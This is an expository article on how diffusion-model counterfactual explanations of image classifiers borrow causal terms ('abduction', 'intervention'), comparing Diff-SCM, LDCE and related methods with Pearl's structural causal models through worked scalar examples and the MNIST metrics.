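# Abduction and intervention in diffusion-based counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

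## Causal counterfactuals, counterfactual explanations and diffusion models

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, or a probability for each of several labels. A counterfactual explanation of its decision is a second picture, almost the same as the first, to which the classifier gives a different label. For example, if turning up the corners of the mouth changes a face's label from "not smiling" to "smiling", we learn something about what the classifier responds to. Researchers now often make these pictures with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The usual procedure adds noise to the real picture (the factual image) and then removes it. During removal, gradients of the classifier being explained (the target model) steer the result towards the other label. These gradients measure how fast a label's score rises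 as each pixel value rises.

Some of this work borrows terms from causal theory. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, call the noising step "abduction" and the steered denoising "generation under intervention". Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use nearly the same terms. Both words have exact definitions in causal theory, so using them in that sense implies fairly strong claims about what a method does.

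### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, builds it from a set V of variables that the model explains, a set U of background conditions that it leaves unexplained, and one function for each variable in V. Fixing the values u of U determines every variable in V, so all randomness in the model comes from U. In the survey *Causal Machine Learning* by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), every variable has its own noise term, and these terms are independent of one another.

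U is usually called exogenous noise, a slightly misleading name when the data are images, because "noise" here does not mean grain or blur. If the digit is the only cause in a model of handwritten digit scans, the exogenous noise of a scan is everything about it that the digit does not determine, such as the slant, the stroke thickness and the position on the page.

An intervention, written do(y), sets a variable Y to the value y from outside. In the model, this replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves the other equations unchanged, so Y no longer depends on its causes. Kaddour and colleagues use the barometer on an espresso machine to illustrate how intervention differs from observation. A reading of zero on a working barometer is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero doesn't change the pressure.

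A counterfactual goes further, because it concerns one case that has already happened. Write X_y(u) for the value that X would have had in situation u, had Y been y. Pearl defines it as the solution for X in the modified model, the one with the constant y in place of Y's equation. Usually nobody knows u, so the calculation takes three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence e about the case to update the distribution of the noise, from P(u) to P(u | e).
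2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the new constant.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the modified equations and the updated noise.

Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that this procedure *defines* what a counterfactual is in an SCM, and that the answer depends strongly on exactly how the noise enters the equations.

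The smallest useful example has one class and one measurement. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

X = μ_Y + U, with μ_0 = −2 and μ_1 = 2,

where U is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Values of X then cluster around −2 for one class and around 2 for the other. Now suppose that someone observes Y = 1 and X = 2.5. What would X have been, had Y been 0? Abduction solves 2.5 = 2 + U and finds U = 0.5. Action sets Y = 0, so that μ_0 takes the place of μ_1. Prediction gives X = −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The case lay half a unit above the average of its old class, and it lies half a unit above the average of its new one.

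The answer is unique because the equation has exactly one solution for U. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* contains the same calculation for a linear model with slope β, where moving the cause from x_0 to x_1 changes the outcome by β(x_1 − x_0) with probability one. The answer is less precise when the evidence is vaguer. If the observer had known only that Y = 1 and X was above 2, abduction would have shown only that U is positive, and the counterfactual would have been a spread of values above −2.

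A fresh draw under do(Y = 0), by contrast, is an interventional sample and does not use the observation X = 2.5. U comes from its original distribution, so X is normal with mean −2 and variance 1, and about two thirds of draws fall between −3 and −1. Both −1.5 and −2.9 are ordinary results. One could not tell such a sample from a counterfactual by its value alone.

Kaddour and colleagues distinguish interventions, which use the prior distribution of the noise, from counterfactuals, which use the posterior. In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the same method answers an interventional question when the abduction step is left empty. A counterfactual answer applies to the particular case because the factual and counterfactual worlds share their background conditions u, an assumption that *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) states explicitly.

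Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference between interventions and counterfactuals with an image of a main object and a background. Sampling under an intervention on the background can produce a very diverse set of images with the right kind of object in them, while sampling from the counterfactual distribution should produce images that look identical to the original except for the background. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that generate video of traffic. A model can predict what happens next from the past footage and an alternative manoeuvre, but the prediction is counterfactual only if it also uses the footage of what actually came next, so that the other road users move as they really did.

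Counterfactual answers are hard to check. Pearl gives the example of asking what share of the patients who recovered under a treatment would have stayed ill without it. No experiment can measure that share, because no patient goes through the same illness both with and without the treatment. The answer has to come from the causal model, and the problem of identifiability is whether other models that fit the data equally well would give the same answer.

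### Counterfactual explanations

What computer scientists call counterfactual explanations come from a different line of work, which deliberately set causal models aside. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to give people reasons for automated decisions without describing how the algorithm works internally. Their standard example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with an income of £45,000. In general, such an explanation gives the values of certain variables that led a model to return one score, and other values, ideally as close to the originals as possible, that would have led it to return a different score if everything else had stayed the same.

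This is an optimisation problem. For a factual input x^F, a target model f and a requested output y', find the input x' that minimises

λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x', x^F).

The first term is a classification loss, which is small when the model gives the requested output y'. The second is a distance d from the factual input. The weight λ balances the two terms, and in practice one raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y'. The optimization changes only the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed. For images, Farid and colleagues replace the square with a general loss and give each term its own weight.

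Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. For one student with a slightly above-average prediction, the explanation was that the prediction would have been average with an LSAT score of 34 instead of 39. The data set codes race as 0 or 1, but with an ordinary squared distance the search returned invalid codes such as 0.3 and −1.0. To avoid this, they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result.

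Wachter and colleagues' method uses no causal model. It treats the variables as if they were independent of one another, an assumption they admit is naive. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and may be irrelevant because the explanation describes what the model does with its inputs. They compare this to explaining why a person trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. Saying that the person would not have trusted somebody born in June correctly describes that belief, whether or not star signs affect character.

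On images, this method can change the classifier's output without visibly changing the image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, say between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that changing any one number changes the score for the new class by only a thousandth as much. If every number moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 196,608 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 2. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the odds of the new class are multiplied by about seven, yet a person would see no difference in the image.

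Gradient descent on the pixels finds changes of this kind because the gradient gives the helpful direction for every pixel at once. Turning up the corners of a mouth would require large changes to a few thousand numbers, which the distance term penalizes heavily. No term in the objective rewards an image for looking like a photograph. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a change too small to notice that flips the label. It meets the definition of a counterfactual explanation but explains nothing that a person could put into words.

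Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem, writing that an adversarial perturbation is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested informally that the altered images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", much as a race code of 0.3 lies outside the space of real students. Nobody can list the permitted images as one can list the permitted values for race, and they concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations in such domains until somebody found a way to characterise natural images.

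Compressing the images first is apparently not enough. Farid and colleagues ran a gradient search over the codes of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns an image into a much shorter code and back, and still obtained only imperceptible, adversarial changes. The changes became more meaningful when they used a diffusion model on the same codes.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns which images are plausible by learning to clean up spoiled ones. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this can produce images of high quality. The spoiling needs no learning. It adds a little Gaussian noise at each of T steps (they used T = 1000), and a single formula jumps straight to any step t:

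x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

Here x_0 is the clean image, written as a long list of pixel values, and x_t is its noised version. The symbol ε stands for a list of the same length whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The number α_t is the share of signal variance left at step t, for pixel values scaled to unit variance. It starts at 1 for the clean image and falls towards 0. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues it ends near 0.00004, which leaves almost pure noise. (Notation varies: Ho and colleagues write ᾱ_t for this quantity and use α_t for the share that survives one single step.)

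Each training example starts with a randomly drawn image, step t and noise list ε, from which x_t is computed. A neural network ε_θ(x_t, t), with parameters θ, then predicts ε from x_t and t alone. Training adjusts θ to make the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² small. This squared error omits the weights that a strict likelihood derivation would put on the different steps, and Ho and colleagues got better pictures without them. On a standard set of small images, the FID, a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

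A noise prediction is also a prediction of the clean image. Solving the noising formula for x_0, with the prediction in place of the true noise, gives

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t.

For a single pixel with x_0 = 2.5, α_t = 0.64 and ε = −0.5, the noised value is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.7. A perfect noise prediction recovers the original value, (1.7 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 2.5, while a prediction of −0.4 gives 2.425. The formula multiplies errors in the predicted noise by √(1 − α_t) / √α_t, which is 0.75 here and about 10 when α_t is 0.01. Even a perfectly trained model gives a blurred one-step estimate from a heavily noised image, because many clean images could have led to the same x_t and the best guess under squared error is their average.

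Generators get round this by going back in small steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a whole family of sampling rules that work with the same trained network:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · z.

The rule estimates the clean image and then noises the estimate again, to the slightly lower level of step t − 1. Most of the noise it puts back is the noise that the network has just predicted. The last term is new: z is a fresh standard normal draw and σ_t sets how much of it enters. One choice of σ_t recovers the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. The choice σ_t = 0 removes all chance from the step and gives the sampler known as DDIM:

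x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t).

In the one-pixel example, with a perfect prediction and α_{t−1} = 0.81, the next value is 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.436 × 0.5, or about 2.03. Under DDIM, the starting noise x_T completely determines the final image. DDIM inversion relies on this determinism to try to run the process backwards, from an image to the noise that regenerates it.

So far the generator produces plausible images of no particular class. Classifier guidance adds the class by way of Bayes' rule. For a noised image x_t and a class y,

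p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y).

Take logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to x_t, written ∇. The term p(y) does not depend on x_t and drops out:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

The last term is the gradient of a classifier. The diffusion model already contains the term before it, since the predicted noise points away from the plausible images: ∇ log p(x_t) is approximately −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − α_t). Substituting this and multiplying through by −√(1 − α_t) turns the sum into a corrected noise prediction,

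ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p_φ(y | x_t),

where p_φ is a classifier with parameters φ. In guided DDIM, ε̂ replaces ε_θ(x_t, t) everywhere in the sampling step, including inside x̂_0. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) introduced this rule in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. The factor s is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule alone gives s = 1. A larger value amounts to raising p(y | x_t) to the power s, which favours images that the classifier assigns to y with great confidence, at the price of variety.

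The scalar model illustrates the sum without any added noise. At X = 2.5, the gradient of log p(X) is about −0.5, a mild pull towards the nearby centre at 2, and the gradient of log p(Y = 0 | X) is about −4. They add up to −4.5, exactly the pull of a normal distribution centred on −2. The inferred noise U = 0.5 does not appear in this sum. Guidance pulls towards the class as a whole, so any connection with the observed case has to come from the point at which denoising starts.

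Guidance can also reintroduce the adversarial problem. Dhariwal and Nichol raised the guidance scale by an order of magnitude without obtaining adversarial examples, but they had trained their classifier on noised images for this purpose. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) remark that classifier-guided sampling can be read as a gradient-based attack on the classifier. The risk is greater for explanations because the classifier being explained has usually been trained only on clean images.

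The procedure from the start of the section adds some noise to the factual image, then denoises it with guidance from the target model towards the requested class. It makes sense without any causal theory as a method for the problem of Wachter and colleagues. The guidance lowers the classification loss, the diffusion model keeps the result among plausible images, and the traces of the factual image that survive the noise keep the result close to the original.

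A causal counterfactual is different from a counterfactual explanation, and the two can require different changes to the same image. Kaddour and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise birds partly by the trees and boughs behind them. An explanation of such a classifier should change the boughs, because the classifier uses them. An intervention on the bird's species would leave the boughs unchanged, because the species did not cause them to be there. Wachter's definition needs no causal model, so what does describing its diffusion version as abduction and intervention add?

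## Why noising and guided denoising are read as abduction and intervention

The causal terms come from Diff-SCM, a framework that Sanchez and Tsaftaris developed to estimate counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. Given a known causal model and one observed image, they wanted to estimate what the image would have looked like if one of its causes had been different. This problem can be posed without a classifier to explain, although they caption their first pictures with the question of how an image should change "in order to be classified as another class", which is what a counterfactual explanation of a classifier shows.

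They make three assumptions:

1. The causal graph is known, and the effect of the intervention is identifiable, meaning that one can work it out from the graph and the available data.
2. The image contains enough information to recover its causes. One can then train an anti-causal predictor, a model that predicts a cause (such as a digit's class) from its effect (the image).
3. The training set has labels for every variable in the causal model.

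Handwritten digits fit these assumptions quite well. A writer decides on a digit and then draws it, a reader can nearly always tell which digit it was, and the standard dataset, MNIST, has a label for every scan. Drawing an arrow from the class "dog" to a photograph of a dog is more of a modelling decision.

### Noising as the weakening of causal links

The argument uses diffusion in continuous time, as formulated by Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. If the noising steps become infinitely small, the noised image x follows the equation

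dx = −½ β_t x dt + √β_t dw.

Here β_t is the rate at which noise enters at time t, and w is Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding independent Gaussian draws. The first term shrinks the image and the second adds noise.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris give each variable of the causal model its own equation of this kind. At time 0, the variables have the causal model's joint distribution. As noise accumulates, the dependencies between them fade, and at time T they are independent Gaussian noise. The exogenous noise terms of a structural causal model are also independent of one another, so Sanchez and Tsaftaris identify each fully noised variable with its exogenous noise u. They stress that diffusion time is a fiction here and is not part of the causal graph.

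In the scalar model from the previous section, noising moves the two class centres from 2 and −2 to 2√α_t and −2√α_t and leaves the variance within each class at 1. Guessing the class from the sign of the clean X is right 97.7% of the time. Guessing from the sign of the noised X is right 94.5% of the time at α_t = 0.64 and 58% of the time at α_t = 0.01. At the end of the usual schedule, the accuracy is barely above one half because the noised X is almost independent of the class.

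Generation goes the other way. The reverse-time equation is

dx = [−½ β_t x − β_t ∇log p_t(x)] dt + √β_t dw̄,

where time runs from T down to 0, dt is negative, w̄ is Brownian motion in that direction and p_t is the distribution of the noised images. The gradient ∇log p_t(x), called the score, is what the denoising network supplies. Sanchez and Tsaftaris read this process as a strengthening of the causal links, and they see its many small steps as convenient places to apply an intervention.

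So far the argument matches distributions and says nothing about individual images. Random noising sends the same image to a different x_T every time, and the final x_T contains almost no information about where it came from. Abduction needs one particular u for one particular image. For this, Sanchez and Tsaftaris turn to a deterministic process that Song and colleagues call the probability flow:

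dx = [−½ β_t x − ½ β_t ∇log p_t(x)] dt.

The probability flow ODE has no random term, and it gives the score half the weight it has in the reverse-time SDE. At every time, the noised images have the same distribution as under random noising, but each image follows one path to one x_T, and that path can be retraced. DDIM follows an equivalent path in finite steps.

Song and colleagues call the resulting code "uniquely identifiable" because the noising process has no trainable parameters, so the data distribution alone determines the code of an image. Two networks trained well enough on the same data would assign the same x_T to the same image. This does not imply that x_T is the exogenous noise of the mechanism that really produced the image, and a match between two Gaussian distributions cannot establish whether it is.

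### Guidance as an intervention

Proposition 1 of Sanchez and Tsaftaris states that one can sample from the distribution of a variable after an intervention on one of its causes by running the reverse process with an additional gradient from an anti-causal predictor. The derivation is short when the model contains only a class Y and an image X that Y causes.

The joint distribution is p(y) · p(x | y). Kaddour and colleagues give the general rule for interventions, the truncated factorisation: delete the factor of the variable that the intervention sets, and keep the others. Deleting p(y) leaves

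p(x | do(y)) = p(x | y).

Setting the class therefore gives the same distribution of images as observing it, provided that nothing else influences both (no confounding). The noise that diffusion adds does not depend on the class, so the equality carries over to every noise level:

p(x_t | do(y)) = ∫ p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0 | do(y)) dx_0 = p(x_t | y).

Bayes' rule then splits the score exactly as it does for classifier guidance:

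∇log p(x_t | do(y)) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(y | x_t).

When this sum replaces the plain score, the reverse process samples from the interventional distribution. The formula is the same as Dhariwal and Nichol's except for the do(y) on the left, and Sanchez and Tsaftaris say that they are reinterpreting an existing algorithm. They add the assumption about the graph, which turns a statement about conditioning into one about intervening. The approach is attractive in practice because it replaces a direct model of how a class produces an image with a diffusion model of the images and a classifier, which is usually easier to train. The class frequency p(y) also drops out of the formula.

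The proposition holds for a guidance scale of 1, which people rarely use in practice. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unconditional model of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) at scale 1, their classifier gave the finished samples a probability of around 50% for the requested class, but the samples did not look like that class. At scale 10 the probability rose to nearly 100% and the FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0. But at any scale above 1 the samples no longer come from p(x | do(y)), so the causal derivation justifies the direction of the added gradient but not the strength that works best.

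### The algorithm

The inputs are the factual image x_F, a requested class y', a guidance scale s, a trained diffusion model ε_θ and an anti-causal predictor p_φ(y | x_t). The predictor has the same design as the first half of the denoising network, with a classification layer on top. Sanchez and Tsaftaris train it separately, and it receives the time step as an input so that it can deal with noised images. The algorithm then runs as follows:

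1. Set x_0 = x_F.
2. For t = 0, 1, …, T − 1, predict the noise ε_θ(x_t, t), compute the estimate x̂_0 of the clean image, and move up one noise level: x_{t+1} = √α_{t+1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t+1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t).
3. Store the result as the exogenous noise, u = x_T.
4. Starting from u, for t = T, T − 1, …, 1, correct the predicted noise with the predictor's gradient: ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇log p_φ(y' | x_t).
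5. After each correction, move down one noise level: x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂.
6. Return x_0 as the counterfactual.

The paper has a misprint in the last term of both updates, which contains √α where DDIM requires √(1 − α). With the printed factor, the first loop would fade the image towards zero instead of turning it into noise.

Line 2 is DDIM inversion, the ordinary DDIM step taken in the opposite direction. It is only approximately reversible, because the network predicts the noise from x_t when stepping up to x_{t+1}, but from x_{t+1} when stepping back. The mismatch shrinks with the step size. In the original DDIM experiments, Song and colleagues encoded and decoded small test images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps and 0.0001 with 1000. Sanchez and Tsaftaris used 1000 steps throughout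 because they found that shorter runs, a main advantage of DDIM for ordinary generation, did not work well for counterfactuals.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris describe this procedure on the page for their code, *Diff-SCM*, as Pearl's strategy of abduction, action and prediction. Lines 1 to 3 are the abduction. The action would normally cut the class off from its causes, but the class has none in a two-variable model, so the action amounts to writing y' into line 4. Lines 4 to 6 are the prediction. The paper therefore puts action and prediction into a single block.

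Merging action and prediction is harmless here. A more important difference from Pearl's method is that the abduction does not take the factual class as input. Pearl's abduction uses all the evidence about a case. In the scalar example, it used both Y = 1 and X = 2.5 to infer U = 0.5. The first loop above receives only the image, which corresponds to X.

An ideal version of the algorithm, with a perfect network, infinitely small steps and s = 1, still gives the wrong counterfactual for the value 2.5. In one dimension the probability flow preserves rank. The value 2.5 exceeds 84.6% of all cases in the two classes combined, so noising maps it to about 1.02, the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution. Guided denoising towards class 0 then places the case at that rank within class 0, at −2 + 1.02 = −0.98. The correct counterfactual is −1.5, because Pearl's calculation ranks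 the case only within its own class, where it exceeds 69% of the others, while the algorithm ranks it among both classes. Guiding the same noise towards the class that the case already has gives 3.02, although the value should stay at 2.5. Images have no single rank, and the size of the error there is hard to guess from this example, but the algorithm still ignores the original class during noising.

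### What the abduction step is for

Sanchez and Tsaftaris regard abduction as the key difference between their method and ordinary guided generation. If u is a fresh Gaussian draw, lines 4 to 6 are the guided DDIM sampler of Dhariwal and Nichol. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, the result is then an interventional sample, whose other features need not agree with those of the factual image. Starting from the inferred u is supposed to make them agree.

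Some evidence suggests that the starting noise determines more than unimportant detail. Song and colleagues generated images from the same x_T with different numbers of DDIM steps and found that most high-level features stayed the same, but they did not change the class. Sanchez and Tsaftaris sampled one noise map, guided it towards a range of ImageNet classes at s = 5, and printed the results side by side. Kaddour and colleagues, who did not develop the method, write that its counterfactuals "share some qualitatively high-level similarities" and differ in their label. Looking at such pictures can support that description, but not the much stronger claim that everything the class does not affect stays fixed.

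### The MNIST experiment

For a quantitative test, Sanchez and Tsaftaris generated counterfactuals for the MNIST test set, choosing a different digit at random as the target for each image. They compared Diff-SCM with two earlier methods. Van Looveren and Klaise's method uses class prototypes to guide the search for a counterfactual, and Schut and colleagues' method repeatedly updates the image using a classifier's gradients, without a diffusion model. Random targets make the task harder than in the earlier papers, where the target was a similar digit, such as a 9 for an image of a 4.

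Two of the measures, IM1 and IM2, come from Van Looveren and Klaise, and lower values are better for both. They use autoencoders, which are best at reconstructing images like those in their training data. IM1 divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the requested digit by the error of one trained only on the original digit. IM2 takes the difference between the reconstructions from the requested digit's autoencoder and from one trained on all digits, and divides the difference by the image's total brightness.

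Neither measure checks whether the generated scan is still close to the factual one. For this, Sanchez and Tsaftaris propose the counterfactual latent divergence (CLD). They train a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a small Gaussian distribution, and measure the distance between two images by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their codes. From the distance between the generated image and the factual one they compute two shares:

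- a, the share of real images of the requested class that are at least as close to the factual image as the generated one is;
- b, the share of real images of the original class that are at least as far from the factual image as the generated one is.

A small a means the change was small by the standards of the new class, and a small b means the image has moved clearly away from the old class. Reducing one tends to increase the other, and CLD = log(eᵃ + eᵇ) is low only when both are small.

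| Method | IM1 | IM2 | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-SCM | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| Schut and colleagues | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

Diff-SCM has the best value in every column. Both earlier methods have IM1 values above 1, so the autoencoder for the original digit still reconstructed their altered scans better than the one for the new digit. With Diff-SCM, the new digit's autoencoder did better, but only slightly.

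CLD ranges from log 2, about 0.69, to about 1.69. An exact copy of the factual image has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 1.31. A fresh drawing of the requested digit that ignores the factual image typically has a = 0.5. If the two digits are so different that b = 0, its CLD is log(e^0.5 + 1), or about 0.97, which is better than Diff-SCM's 1.08. Real digits overlap more than that, so fresh drawings would probably do worse. Still, an image can have a low CLD even if it has lost the original's slant and stroke thickness, which abduction is meant to preserve. The published results do not include a comparison with guided denoising from fresh noise, which would have isolated the contribution of abduction.

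Sanchez and Tsaftaris also used CLD to choose the guidance scale, trying values from 0 to 3. At s = 0 the predictor has no influence, so the algorithm only reconstructs the factual image and CLD is high. At s = 3 the gradient dominates, and the image becomes the requested digit but no longer resembles the original, so CLD is also high. CLD was lowest at s = 0.7, which they then used for all MNIST experiments. Some of the method's advantage on CLD may therefore come from tuning on that measure, though this does not apply to its results on IM1 and IM2.

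Diff-SCM's counterfactuals for ImageNet photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels, were judged only by eye, because neither of the earlier methods could produce counterfactuals for that dataset. The quantitative evidence for Diff-SCM therefore comes only from images of the ten handwritten digits, using a causal model with a single arrow.

### From three steps to two

A year later, Farid and colleagues brought this vocabulary into work on explanations. They reduce recent diffusion-based methods for explaining classifiers to two steps, "abduction" (noising) and "interventional generation" (denoising under the target model's gradients). Their description omits Pearl's separate action step, the causal graph and the exogenous noise. Their own method, Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (LDCE), follows the same two steps but works on an autoencoder's compressed codes.

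Behind the familiar names, the operations differ from those of Diff-SCM:

| | Sanchez and Tsaftaris | Farid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would the image have been under another class? | What change makes the target model answer differently? |
| Noising | DDIM inversion, deterministic | Random noising with a fresh draw |
| Noise level | Full, all 1000 steps | Partial, at most halfway through the schedule |
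| Source of the guiding gradient | Anti-causal predictor trained for the purpose on noised images | The target model itself |
| Repeated runs on one image | Same result | Different results |

A method that replaces DDIM inversion with random noising also has to stop noising early. DDIM inversion computes the noise map from the factual image, so the map can in principle contain everything about that image. A fresh random draw has no information about the image, which is then present only in the term √α_t · x_0. At the end of the usual schedule √α_t is about 0.006, so the factual image has almost no influence on the denoising that follows. Random noising all the way would therefore turn the procedure into the interventional sampling that Sanchez and Tsaftaris wanted to avoid. When the noising stops early, the result resembles the original because the original was never fully erased.

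This is a sensible way to keep an image similar, but abduction in Pearl's procedure means inference, and this step infers nothing about the case. Farid and colleagues note that their abduction step introduces randomness, which they consider an advantage because different draws lead to different explanations of the same decision. They recommend running several. In Pearl's procedure, a counterfactual has a spread of values only if the evidence leaves the exogenous noise uncertain, whereas in LDCE the spread comes from noise that the procedure itself adds.

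Taking the gradient from a target model changes which variable the intervention could act on. Proposition 1 is about a cause of the image, which its predictor estimates. A target model's output is an effect of the image, so the proposition as stated does not cover it. The change is still necessary for explanation because, as Farid and colleagues point out, Diff-SCM ties its classifier to the denoising network and so cannot explain an arbitrary classifier trained by someone else.

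Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) still use the original reading in *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation*. They generate counterfactual images to train an image-text matching model to recognise a camel by its hump rather than by the desert behind it. They use an altered picture, with another animal in the camel's place, as a negative example. Their method follows Diff-SCM closely: DDIM inversion is the abduction step, which weakens causal links, and the gradient of an anti-causal predictor carries out the action. They add one variable to the graph, for everything in the image that the label does not cause. They also reuse CLD, and find that guidance scales between 5 and 20 on ImageNet give lower values than an earlier counterfactual method with the same purpose. The best scale for MNIST was 0.7, so a scale tuned on one data set is unlikely to suit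 another.

Li and colleagues prefer inversion to random noise because it interferes less with the features that should stay. They concede that the recovered noise "inevitably retains certain causal features related to the label", and rely on the guidance to correct them. In the scalar example, too, the noise largely reveals the class, since about 98% of the cases in class 1 receive a positive noise value. Yet the theorem Li and colleagues use to justify their counterfactuals assumes that the recovered noise is independent of the label.

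## Noising the image: random draws, inversion and how far to go

Papers on diffusion counterfactuals use "abduction" for three different computations. Each turns the factual image x_F into a noisier image x_t, and guided denoising starts from x_t. They differ in where the noise comes from and whether they use the image's existing label.

### Three procedures

**Random noising** draws a fresh ε from the standard normal distribution and jumps straight to the chosen level:

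x_t = √α_t · x_F + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

LDCE starts this way, but uses the autoencoder's code of the image in place of x_F. Farid and colleagues describe the earlier explanation methods DiME, ACE and DVCE the same way. They also describe Diff-SCM this way, although it uses inversion.

**DDIM inversion without the label** computes the noise from the image. It starts at x_0 = x_F and repeats the step

x_{t+1} = √α_{t+1} · (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + √(1 − α_{t+1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t).

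Diff-SCM works like this, and so does the prompt-learning method of Li and colleagues.

**DDIM inversion with the label** uses the same formula but replaces ε_θ(x_t, t) with ε_θ(x_t, t, y_F), where y_F is the factual label. It needs a conditional diffusion model, which is trained with the label as an extra input. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) builds its counterfactuals on this inversion. The encoder analysed in *The Causal Round Trip* (Wu, Wang and Li, 2025) also takes a variable's causes as input. When the aim is to explain a classifier, the natural label is the classifier's own prediction. TIME, a method described in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2024), looks for the image's latent code under a text token for the predicted class.

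Rasal and colleagues object that the first two procedures use only the image and leave out its causes, which are half of the evidence. They argue that inversion with the label is "in line with Pearlian abduction". Their practical reason for including the label is that, with a perfect network, inversion and regeneration under the same label cancel exactly, so an intervention that changes nothing returns the factual image.

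Rasal and colleagues write, confusingly, that conditioning makes the recovered noise "encode information pertaining to" the causes. In a structural causal model the noise is independent of the causes, so the recovered noise should ideally contain no information about them. Giving the network the label helps because the recovered noise then doesn't have to encode it.

The label helps only if the network uses it. Rasal and colleagues report that conditional diffusion models tend to ignore their condition, because the noise added in training weakens the link between label and image. If the network ignores the label, inversion works as it would without one, even though the label appears in the formula.

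A method like Diff-SCM could in principle use the factual label during noising without a new diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, combining the unconditional noise prediction with the classifier's gradient for y_F, at scale 1, gives the noise prediction conditioned on y_F. Diff-SCM already has a classifier that works on noised images, but it uses the gradient only during denoising, for the new class.

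### What each procedure returns for one number

The scalar example shows how much these choices matter. The class centres are μ_0 = −2 and μ_1 = 2. The observed case has Y = 1 and X = 2.5, so U = 0.5 and the correct counterfactual is −1.5. Suppose the network is perfect, the steps are infinitely small and the guidance is exact, with scale 1.

Noised values of class y follow a normal distribution with mean √α_t · μ_y. The variance is α_t + (1 − α_t) = 1 at every level, so the score within the class is −(x − √α_t · μ_y). Putting this into the probability flow from the previous section gives

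dx = [−½ β_t x + ½ β_t (x − √α_t · μ_y)] dt = −½ β_t √α_t · μ_y dt.

The class centre √α_t · μ_y moves at the same rate, because √α_t shrinks at the rate ½ β_t √α_t. The distance between a case and its class centre therefore stays constant throughout the noising.

Inversion with the label keeps the case 0.5 above the centre of class 1. At full noise both class centres are at zero, so the code is 0.5, which is U. Denoising towards class 0 then keeps the case 0.5 above that class's centre as the centre moves to −2, so the result is −1.5.

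Without the label, the flow models both classes together and preserves a case's rank among all cases. It encodes 2.5 as about 1.02 and returns about −0.98, as calculated in the previous section. The code is too high because it still contains information about the class. Codes average about 0.8 in class 1 and −0.8 in class 0, whereas U averages zero in both. The error also varies from case to case, so the cases keep their order but their distances from the class centre change. An exactly average member of class 1 comes back as −1.33 instead of −2, and one that is one unit below the class average comes back as −1.80 instead of −3.

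Random noising puts the case at 2.5√α + √(1 − α) · ε. Its distance from the centre of class 0, which is at −2√α, is therefore 4.5√α + √(1 − α) · ε. Denoising keeps that distance, and the result is

−2 + 4.5√α + √(1 − α) · ε.

The table gives the results at several depths. For random noising, it shows the mean and standard deviation over draws of ε, and the flip rate, which is how often a classifier assigns the result to the requested class. Here the flip rate is the share of draws that end up below zero, where a value more probably belongs to class 0.

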